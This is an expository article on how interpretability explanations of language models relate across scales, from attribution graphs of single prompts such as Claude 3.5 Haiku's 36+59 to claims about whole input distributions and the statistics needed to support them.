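# Connecting interpretability across scales: from explanations of single examples to the behaviour of a model over a dataset

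## The scales at which a model can be explained

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Hanna points out in the lecture *NLP1* that developers have a model's architecture, weights, data and training procedure and still do not know how it works. Most studies explain either one output on one input or the model's average behaviour over a task, and it is seldom clear how the two kinds of explanation are related. This is partly because "explaining the model" can mean several things, depending on which inputs the explanation has to cover.

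Take a small sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "36+59=" with 95. Two companion papers from Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025), look into how it does so. There are at least four questions one could be asking:

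- Why did the model answer 95 to this sum? (One input.)
- How does it handle sums like this one, say those that add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9? (A group of similar inputs.)
- How does it add, over all sums of two numbers below 100? (A stated distribution of inputs, here 10,000 sums.)
- What do its weights compute, whatever the text? (Every input the model could receive.)

The scale of an explanation is the set of inputs over which it has to hold. A single-example explanation, usually called a "local explanation" in the literature, accounts for why the model gave one output on one input. A prompt family is a group of prompts in the same task on which the model uses similar internal machinery. A distributional claim describes the model's behaviour or mechanism over a stated distribution of inputs. A global explanation has to hold for every input, or every input in a stated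 domain.

A distributional claim can be true despite exceptions, because a distribution gives each input a weight. For example, "on most two-digit sums the model gets the last digit from a lookup" stays true if a few hundred sums work some other way. One such sum would make a global explanation of the same domain false. Outside toy domains, nobody has the distribution itself. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a theoretical paper, starts from a generic distribution over inputs and then offers a fixed dataset as a practical proxy.

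### The parts inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one new token at a time. At each token position it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers, each with several attention heads, move information from one position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within a position using many simple units called neurons. The model uses the residual stream at the final position to compute a score for every possible next token.

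Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers its layers compute from a particular input, so an explanation based on activations starts with evidence about only the examples that produced them.

Single neurons are hard to explain because they are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with attention heads and cites evidence that whole layers are too coarse a unit. Polysemanticity seems to arise partly from superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the model that respond to an interpretable property, such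 as "this number ends in 6".

Researchers can find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. A transcoder is similar, but it imitates what an MLP layer does to its input, which lets researchers trace the computation from feature to feature. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised error in reproducing the MLP outputs is about 22%, so any explanation based on its features starts as a hypothesis about the model.

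Researchers test such hypotheses by intervening on part of the model and seeing what changes. Ablation removes or zeroes the part. Activation patching replaces its activation with the one it had on a different input, which is a more realistic comparison than zero. Hanna illustrates both with GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a sentence that begins "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", where any sensible continuation is above 32. In the illustration, the model gives "35" a probability of 0.40. Zeroing the output of one component lowers this to 0.15, and patching lowers it to 0.05.

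A circuit is a small subgraph of the model that researchers think causes a behaviour. Ablating the circuit should impair the behaviour, but ablating the rest of the model should not. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the computation the model performs. An unfaithful explanation can still sound right and even predict the right output.

### One sum, and all the others

For the single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues drew an attribution graph (a graph of the features active on that prompt and their estimated effects on each other and on the output). It shows several parallel lines of computation. A rough one combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". A precise one uses only the last digits. Features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a lookup feature, written "_6 + _9", which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines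 the two results, a sum near 92 and a final digit of 5, to get 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this by reversing the sign of the features for the final 6. The model confidently answered 98, which kept the original tens digit but had the ones digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91 rather than the 92 expected from the same reasoning, and they caution against reading much into such numbers. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the features behind the answer were the same as before, so its account did not help explain the computation.

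All of that concerns one sum, but the lookup feature suggests a group. Going by its label, it should be used in every sum that pairs a final 6 with a final 9, which is 200 of the 10,000. Lindsey and colleagues also found it active well outside arithmetic, in a table of astronomical measurements, a column of steadily rising costs, and academic citations. One citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to supply the year. The answer is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998. Inputs can therefore share part of a mechanism even if a person looking at them would not group them together. They can also share that part without sharing a whole circuit, since the citation also relies on features for the journal's founding date, which no plain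 sum needs.

To study addition as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues also recorded each feature's activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted it as a square grid. A feature that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular lattice. Because the grid covers every pair in this range, they treat each plot as a complete description of how the feature's activity depends on the two numbers, for prompts of this form.

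The wider view also answers something that no single sum could, namely why there is a lookup step at all. A feature fires when its total input *h* is above zero. If the feature reads the two numbers directly, *h*(*a*, *b*) is a contribution from *a* plus a contribution from *b* plus a constant, and it follows that

*h*(1, 4) + *h*(2, 3) = *h*(1, 3) + *h*(2, 4).

Suppose the feature fires on both 1+4 and 2+3. Then the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive, and the feature also fires on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. Computing a feature that fires on exactly the pairs that sum to 5 therefore requires an intermediate step. This follows from how the features work, so it holds for every pair of numbers, and we don't have to sample sums to check it.

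Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a rival description at the same scale, or perhaps just a different view of the same thing. They studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers on a generalised helix, a spiral that encodes a number's size and its position in several repeating cycles. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which manipulates the helices for *a* and *b* to produce the one for *a* + *b*. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of that method, but they also found important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, that a description in terms of cycles does not capture. The two teams studied different models, so neither result refutes the other. Keeping only the helix preserves much of a model's performance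 on addition, but that result describes performance across many sums, and any particular sum may be an exception.

The broadest scale is every possible input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, another paper from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, without reference to any context. Weights are the natural place to start because they are the same for every input. The direct connection from the "_6 + _9" feature to outputs ending in 5, for example, has the same strength in a sum, a citation or a poem. Nobody has an account of this sort for a whole general-purpose language model, but one does exist for a network that does only one thing. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports a full verification of a small transformer that performs *n*-digit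 addition. That network is easier to explain largely because its every input is a sum.

### Scale, size of part and Marr's levels

Whether an explanation is "local" or "global" depends on how many inputs it covers, not on how large a part of the model it describes. Hanna lists layers, attention heads, neurons and subspaces as possible targets of patching, and one can patch any of them on a single prompt or across ten thousand.

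A virtual weight is the direct connection strength between two units that the model's weights imply. It is tiny but global, a single number that is the same on every input. The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has roughly 331 million virtual weights. A weight that is the same on every input may still not matter on any of them. Among the virtual weights from the token "IN" to the possible next tokens, the largest points to "utions", but it is useless because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

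The opposite case, coarse and yet local, is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME treats the entire model as a sealed box and explains one prediction. Given a model *f* and an input *x*, it makes many altered copies of *x*, records the model's output on each, and looks for a simple model *g*, typically a linear one with few terms, that minimises

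*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*).

Here *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on the altered copies, π gives more weight to copies close to *x*, and Ω penalises complexity. The resulting explanation treats the whole computation from input to output as a single step, and it holds only near *x*.

Scales can also be confused with the three levels at which David Marr, in cognitive science, proposed analysing an information-processing system. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies these levels to machine learning. The computational level concerns the system's goal, which in our example is adding two numbers. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that achieve the goal, here combining a rough total with a last-digit lookup. The implementation level concerns how hardware or software realises them, here through particular layers and weights.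 One can ask about each level for 36+59 alone or for all 10,000 sums.

The mix-up is understandable, because the usual methods at each level do tend to come with a usual scale. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), for instance, places behavioural tests at the computational level and feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction, at the algorithmic level. Behavioural tests normally run over many sentences. Going down a level there looks like going from many inputs to one. Go down once more and the pattern breaks, since weights belong at or near the bottom and hold for every input. (Only "near", because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes, neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.)

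### Where "local" and "global" come from

The terms "local" and "global" are older than the study of large language models. Sharkey and colleagues describe how, as neural networks became too large to read, researchers tried to explain why a model had made a particular decision. LIME is one method from this work. Later researchers studied how a model solves a general class of problems, and this became mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside the network. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, published by Danilevsky and colleagues in 2020, already treated the distinction between explaining an individual prediction and explaining the whole prediction process as standard, citing reviews from 2018.

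*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen et al., 2021) adds a third type to local and global explanations: class explanations, which cover all inputs that lead to one output category. Madsen and colleagues also note that printing all of a model's weights would count as a global explanation, though arguably the hardest one to understand.

Surveys of language models have mostly kept the distinction between local (instance-level) and global (model-level) explanation, but they disagree on what "global" means. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, use it for explanations of the entire model. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, use it for explanations of the mechanism over the entire data distribution, and add that a physician with one patient will want a local explanation and a scientist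 a global one. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, require a global explanation to be a good approximation on a region of inputs relevant to the task, and a local one to be a good approximation on a small ball around one input. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) uses "global" both for a model's full set of parameters, which does not depend on any input, and for a pattern found by pooling attention maps over a dataset, which depends entirely on the dataset.

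Local explanations are not always easier to find than global ones. Researchers in language processing favour local explanations because single predictions are easier to inspect and validate, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026). But *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) analysed the computational complexity of finding the smallest set of input features that is enough to determine a model's output. For neural networks, it is easier to find the smallest set that works for every input than the smallest set for one given input. This result applies to subsets of the input and does not carry over to circuits.

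*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* also uses "local" for a circuit that accounts for a feature in the middle of the network, regardless of the number of inputs. Singh and colleagues equate "global" with "mechanistic", and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this. It is probably the most misleading usage, because an attribution graph describes only one prompt and is as mechanistic as any explanation in the field.

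## Explaining one example, and why studies stay at one scale

The attribution graph is probably the most developed way to explain a single output of a language model. Ameisen and colleagues make one by rewriting the model's computation on a prompt so that the effects of its parts on each other are simple sums, then removing the parts that hardly matter.

### Building the graph

MLP layers are difficult to trace through because they are nonlinear, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the others. The researchers therefore replace them with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the feature activations at each layer, the transcoder's version of the MLP output at layer *n* is

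*ŷ*ₙ = *W*₁ₙ*a*₁ + *W*₂ₙ*a*₂ + … + *W*ₙₙ*a*ₙ,

where each *W* is a table of learned weights. Training pushes *ŷ*ₙ towards the true MLP output while keeping few features active.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which shortens the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders (one per layer) produce a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model passes the information along step by step, the graph doesn't show that.

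Swapping the transcoder in for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. (The researchers had limited these to prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.) Errors also build up from layer to layer. For each prompt they want to explain, they therefore make two corrections:

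- They add an error term at every layer and token position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there.
- They freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation factors (which rescale the residual stream) at the values these had when the original model processed the prompt.

The result is a local replacement model, which matches every activation and output of the original on this prompt. The error terms make up any difference, so the two would match even if the transcoder were poor, and the match is no evidence that they work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

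Freezing also makes the effects between features linear. If a feature *s* has activation *a*, and its connection to a later feature *t* has strength *w*, then the edge between them is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a* × *w*,

and the total input to *t* is the sum of the edges leading into it. Edges can start at features, input tokens or error terms, and they end at features or at the scores for possible next tokens. Nothing leads into an error term, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

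Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its edges: a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has an influence of 0.2. The influence of one node on another is the sum over all the paths between them. With the rescaled edges in a matrix *A*, that sum is

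*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses an open-source version of the method, saves work earlier by computing edges for only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

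A person then labels the remaining features, groups those with similar roles into supernodes, and tests the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

### Testing the graph for 36+59

Besides the final-digit pathway, the graph for 36+59 has two pathways that estimate the size of the sum, one more precisely than the other. If the graph is right, breaking one pathway should leave the others working. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of one supernode at a time. Reversing the "ends in 6" features, the change that made the model answer 98, suppressed the "_6 + _9" lookup and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95, but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly unchanged. Reversing the features for the rough size of the two numbers suppressed the estimate of the sum but left the final-digit pathway alone. Reversing the lookup features themselves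 spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5, as expected if the other pathways determine the sum only roughly.

When the researchers reversed the "ends in 6" features, what happened to the features for the sum and to the answer is much better evidence than the fall in the lookup features. With attention frozen, a direct edge between two features describes a fixed linear effect, so the lookup features were almost certain to fall. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect, and they reversed features because setting them to zero was often too weak to change the output. These results support the outline of the mechanism but give little evidence about whether the individual edges have the right sizes.

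The labels depended on evidence from outside the prompt. The researchers at first mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because they judged it by the text around its activations in ordinary documents. Seeing the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums made the two much easier to tell apart.

### How accurate the graphs are

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged over all nodes with more weight on influential ones, so a path that is only partly explained gets partial credit.

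For one example prompt on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the gap between the two scores. If 78% of the input at each step came from features, a path of four steps would keep only 0.78⁴, or about 37%, of its influence. Pruning lowers the scores further because the removed nodes count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

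A replacement model that predicts the original model's outputs better does not necessarily give a better graph. In a joint review of the method published in August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode reported a replacement score of 0.723 for one type of transcoder on GPT-2. When they trained that transcoder further to imitate the model's outputs, the divergence between the outputs fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score dropped slightly, to 0.705.

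Both scores describe the local replacement model, so neither shows that the original model works the same way. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The comparison ignores signs, so it does not test whether the graph is right about which features excite others and which suppress them.

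*DifFRACT* (2026) reports similar correlations for three image generators, with medians of 0.69, 0.64 and 0.57. These results suggest that the 0.72 was not peculiar to one laboratory's language model. Because image generators are a different kind of model, the lower medians don't show that graphs have become less accurate since 2025.

A harder test disturbs the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compares the effects. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grow with each layer, more in the size of the effects than in their direction, so long chains of features in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

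*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a problem that begins within a single layer. The paper compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLP layers they imitate. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change after a small change in each input. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from features that closely match a single neuron, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. Some shortfall is unavoidable because a few dozen active features cannot reproduce the whole table, but an equal number of the model's own neurons did better by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers. The result covers mainly per-layer transcoders and only small changes to the input, but it suggests that many nodes in such graphs help reproduce a layer's output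 without reflecting how the layer computes it.

### What one graph can establish

A graph backed by successful interventions is evidence of roughly how particular features contributed to the model's answer on a single prompt, and even this account can have large gaps.

One of them comes from freezing attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph's explanation is essentially that "Sally" appeared earlier. The graph takes the model's attention to that word as given and doesn't explain it. To explain it, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. They found that some of the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and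 uncles in particular. When they stopped those heads from matching on the "name of aunt/uncle" features, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. However, to keep track of which head carried which effect, they replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, which made effects through the MLP layers nonlinear. They warn that the resulting edges may be highly specific to the prompt.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, and sometimes the model gives an answer because a feature was *not* active. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found such cases by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they needed a second example to explain the first. Error terms can also hide the reason for an answer. When the model refused a request for malware written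 in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

Even without these gaps, the graph would only be what the joint review calls an "execution trace", which in programming is a record of the steps a program took in one run, without the branches it did not take. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and their co-authors explain that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, directly, how it computes *x* + *y*. The graph for 36 + 59 has no lookup features for other pairs of digits, because those features were not active. It therefore does not rule out that the model handles 50 + 50 in a completely different way.

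Features that look general on one prompt can also be narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. But each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features were more specialised in larger transcoders.

The review raises a related worry about structure that exists only across inputs. If a model represents numbers along a helix, the position of 36 has meaning only in relation to 35 and 37. A transcoder is trained to preserve information, not geometry, so it can "shatter" the helix into separate features for separate cases. A graph made from these features could be accurate for every individual sum without showing the helix.

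A more basic argument is that we cannot tell from a single example which directions in a layer are features. Suppose a layer's activation on some input is the vector *x*, and we ask which direction mattered for the output. We can always answer with the direction of *x* itself, since *x* is all that the rest of the model receives from that layer. We could also write *x* as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, all exactly right for this input. If we always chose the direction of *x*, every input would have its own feature and no two explanations would have anything in common. To find the directions that a model reuses, we have to look at many activations.

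Attribution graphs get around this by taking their features from a transcoder already trained on a large body of text, about 16 billion tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the explanation of a single example already depends on a distribution. It also depends on chance in how the transcoder is trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and most features in one had no close match in the other. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, and nearly half of these were copies of single neurons. Two teams could therefore explain the same output of the same model with largely different features.

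### Why studies stay at one scale

Calderon and Reichart have come closest to counting how many studies work at each scale. They had a language model classify 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024, and when one of them checked 100 by hand, over 90% of the labels were correct. Within natural language processing, 57.3% of papers gave local explanations and 42.7% gave global ones. In other fields that use language models and similar tools, 61.7% were local. This share varied with what people needed, and was 66.5% in healthcare and 25% in neuroscience. Their scheme treats mechanistic interpretability as global by default, so it would probably misclassify a paper about attribution graphs. It also has no category for papers that connect the two scales. Researchers in the field commonly believe that few papers do this, but nobody seems to have measured it.

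Studies may stay at one scale for several practical reasons. The linearity that makes attribution graphs possible holds for only one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the model as becoming "locally linear around that input". The strength of an edge includes the attention patterns of that prompt, so it can't be carried over to another prompt, where attention will be different. Part of the connection, the virtual weight, stays the same across prompts, but the graph adds it together with the part that changes.

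Methods that start from a whole task have a different restriction, which is that they usually need matched pairs of inputs. Activation patching takes replacement activations from a second input, and researchers usually choose one that differs from the first in a single respect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, using pairs such as "The parents" (followed by "are") and "The parent" (followed by "is"). For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 to test it. Matched pairs work well for grammar, but ordinary text doesn't come in pairs, and for many behaviours nobody knows what the matching input would be. Arora and colleagues also searched for circuits without pairs, by comparing each activation with zero, and report that their main findings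 held. They still used the pairs to test these circuits, so they haven't shown that a circuit can be checked without matched data.

The two scales also have separate measures of success. Ameisen and colleagues had to invent many of theirs, partly because earlier work had evaluated circuits for entire tasks. Arora and colleagues follow that earlier work and define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *M* as

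E[*m*(*C*, *x*) − *m*(∅, *x*)] / E[*m*(*M*, *x*) − *m*(∅, *x*)].

Here *m* is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, ∅ is the model with every part ablated, and E is the average over the dataset. A perfect circuit scores 1. But a score of 0.9 could mean that the circuit recovers 90% of the effect on every sentence, or all of it on nine sentences out of ten and none on the tenth. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases. A replacement score describes only one graph, so it gives no information about the other sentences.

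Papers also use the same terms for different measures, which makes this worse. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is ablated, so their ideal value is 0, while for an attribution graph it is 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines faithfulness as the average divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the model, so its ideal value is also 0. A researcher comparing a single-example explanation with a task circuit would find hardly any published figures on the same scale.

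The last obstacle is the time people need to read the graphs. Computing a graph also takes a while (*DifFRACT* needed 23 to 46 minutes on average for each one in two image generators), but many can easily be computed in parallel, and by August 2025 users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method of grouping features that covered all the cases they needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* also relies on human experts to get from each graph to a circuit.

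*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a method meant to remove this bottleneck. The method measures how each feature responds to a set of related prompts and groups features that respond alike. On two prompts about capital cities, the grouped graphs had an average completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. These scores count only grouped features, yet they are close to those of some ungrouped graphs. However, two prompts on one familiar topic provide little evidence.

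### The case for staying local

Single-example explanations are still useful in their own right. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular wrong answer needs an explanation of that answer, and Calderon and Reichart expect developers debugging unusual cases to prefer local explanations for this reason.

One example is also enough to prove that something is possible. A single addition problem can show that a model's description of its own method is wrong, and one well-tested case of planning ahead would show that the model can plan. These claims don't need a sample because they aren't about how often something happens.

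Finally, graphs are a good source of hypotheses. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that mechanisms inside models are often too surprising to guess in advance, so researchers need ways to explore them before they know what to test. A detailed picture of one example gives researchers more to generalise from than an average does, because averaging can erase a mechanism that matters on only a few inputs. An average over many examples may be enough to show whether two features interact strongly, as long as the threshold is low enough to keep rarely used connections, but it usually loses the information needed to work out what the interaction does.

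Even debugging can require many examples. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions using retrieved documents, and builds attribution graphs for their answers. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs, while answers unfaithful to the documents had more fragmented ones. The paper uses this difference to train a classifier that judges a single new answer from its graph, but the classifier could learn the difference only from the graphs of many answers.

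## What a claim about a whole distribution requires

Suppose a researcher has explained a model's behaviour on twelve prompts and found the same mechanism each time. If she then writes that "the model uses this mechanism", she could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

Let *D* be a distribution over inputs. Let *m*(*x*) be 1 if the mechanism operates on input *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Let *e*(*x*) be the size of its effect on *x*, such as how far the correct answer's score falls when researchers ablate the mechanism.

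| The mechanism operates | Formal statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| on some input | *m*(*x*) = 1 for at least one *x* that *D* can produce | one example with a faithful explanation |
| on a stated share of inputs | P(*m*(*x*) = 1) ≥ *p* for *x* drawn from *D* | faithful explanations of a random sample from *D*, with a confidence bound |
| on average | E[*e*(*x*)] = *μ* for *x* drawn from *D* | interventions on a random sample from *D*, with the uncertainty of the mean |
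| on every input | *m*(*x*) = 1 for every *x* that *D* can produce | a check of every input, or a proof that covers them all |

A mechanism that operates on every input also operates on at least any given share of inputs, and one that operates on a share above zero operates on at least one input. The average effect doesn't fit into this ordering, because it can be zero even when the mechanism affects every input.

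Addition is a rare case where evidence about every input is available. Ameisen and colleagues recorded their features on all 10,000 sums, so we know when each feature is active on prompts of that form. Their argument that no feature can detect "sums to 5" in a single step is a proof, so it needs no sample. But even here, the interventions that tested how the features affect the answer covered far fewer prompts, so the evidence about a feature's effects is less complete than the evidence about when it is active.

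### Effects that cancel

An attention head might add 1 to the correct answer's score on half of the inputs in *D* and subtract 1 on the rest. Its mean effect would be ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. A search that keeps only the components with a large mean effect would discard this head, although removing it changes the score on every input.

The mean of the absolute effect, E[|*e*(*x*)|], is 1, so it would reveal the head. Splitting the data would also work if someone can find what distinguishes the two halves. For example, if the head helps with singular subjects and hurts with plural ones, the separate means are +1 and −1.

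A mean above zero is ambiguous, as is a circuit's average faithfulness. To use the mean to estimate the share of inputs on which the effect is positive, we need to know how large the effect can be. If *e*(*x*) never exceeds *b*, then *μ* ≤ *b* × P(*e*(*x*) > 0), so the effect is positive on at least *μ*/*b* of the inputs. With a mean of 0.5 and a maximum of 5, that is at least 10%.

### How far a random sample goes

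Let *q* be the share of inputs in *D* that lack the mechanism. The chance that *n* random inputs all show it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *q* that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 12 prompts this is about 22%, so the mechanism could be missing from more than a fifth of inputs even though every example showed it. For 300 prompts it is about 1%. In large samples the bound is close to 3/*n*, so getting down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. A single exception among 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. (For behaviours that matter even when they are rarer than this, random sampling is a poor tool.)

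Hand-picked prompts support neither bound, because the formula assumes that the inputs were chosen at random. The twelve "during" prompts that Ameisen and colleagues wrote by hand were enough to rule out a general "say 'during'" feature among those the team had found. But if some feature had been active on all twelve, they would have had no basis for estimating how often it is active on other such prompts.

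A large number of prompts doesn't help much if they are near copies of each other. If researchers build 300 prompts from ten random templates, and the model treats all prompts from one template alike, they effectively have ten examples, for which the bound is 26%.

No sample of this kind covers every input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a stronger negative result for several older methods. Two of these are gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables. They count an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's answer alone did not rule out. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could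 be a decision tree of any depth. This holds for any finite number of explanations. Given any predictions on a finite set of other inputs, one can construct a function that makes those predictions and still produces the required explanations, by adjusting the function only on a tiny part of the input space.

The explanations become informative once the user knows that the function is simple, for instance that its gradient changes slowly or that the tree has limited depth. The proofs cover tabular data, not language models or circuits, but a similar problem applies to a circuit found on 300 prompts, unless something about the weights limits what the model can do on all other prompts.

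This is compatible with the 1% bound because Günther and colleagues ask what a user can exclude with certainty, and they leave high-probability arguments to future research. A claim about the share of inputs that are exceptions needs to hold only with high probability. It is also less informative, since a 1% bound doesn't show which inputs are the exceptions.

### The premises of the inference

The 1% bound deals only with the luck of the draw. Going from explained examples to a conclusion about the inputs people care about takes four premises:

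- The researchers drew the examples at random from *D*.
- Each explanation is faithful.
- "The same mechanism" has a criterion, and the examples meet it.
- *D* matches the inputs of interest.

The sampling premise fails if researchers choose prompts where the model answers correctly, the graph is readable or the intervention works. Their conclusion then holds, at best, for such prompts. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, warns that many findings about model internals rest on small sets of examples, which raises concerns about cherry-picking and overfitting.

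Even a random sample can mislead if researchers use it both to find a hypothesis and to test it. Suppose they screen 10,000 neurons, each responding at random to half of all inputs. On 12 prompts, about 2.4 neurons (10,000 ÷ 2¹²) will respond every time by luck. The review proposes that statisticians develop methods for testing many hypotheses at once. Testing the surviving hypothesis on a fresh sample would also work.

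Unfaithful explanations are a separate problem that a larger sample doesn't fix. If a method wrongly reports the mechanism on a fraction *f* of the inputs that lack it, the chance that all *n* prompts appear to show it is (1 − *q*(1 − *f*))ⁿ, and the bound on *q* grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). With 300 prompts, the bound is 1% if *f* = 0 and 10% if *f* = 0.9, and there is no bound if *f* = 1.

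One rough check for such false positives is to run the method on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with its weights randomised so that the network has learned nothing about sentiment. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also predicted whether the review was positive with some success.

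The correlations disappear after correcting for the number of tests. A probe's success can be harder to dismiss, because it may be well above chance but no better than on a random network, which a comparison with chance alone would not show.

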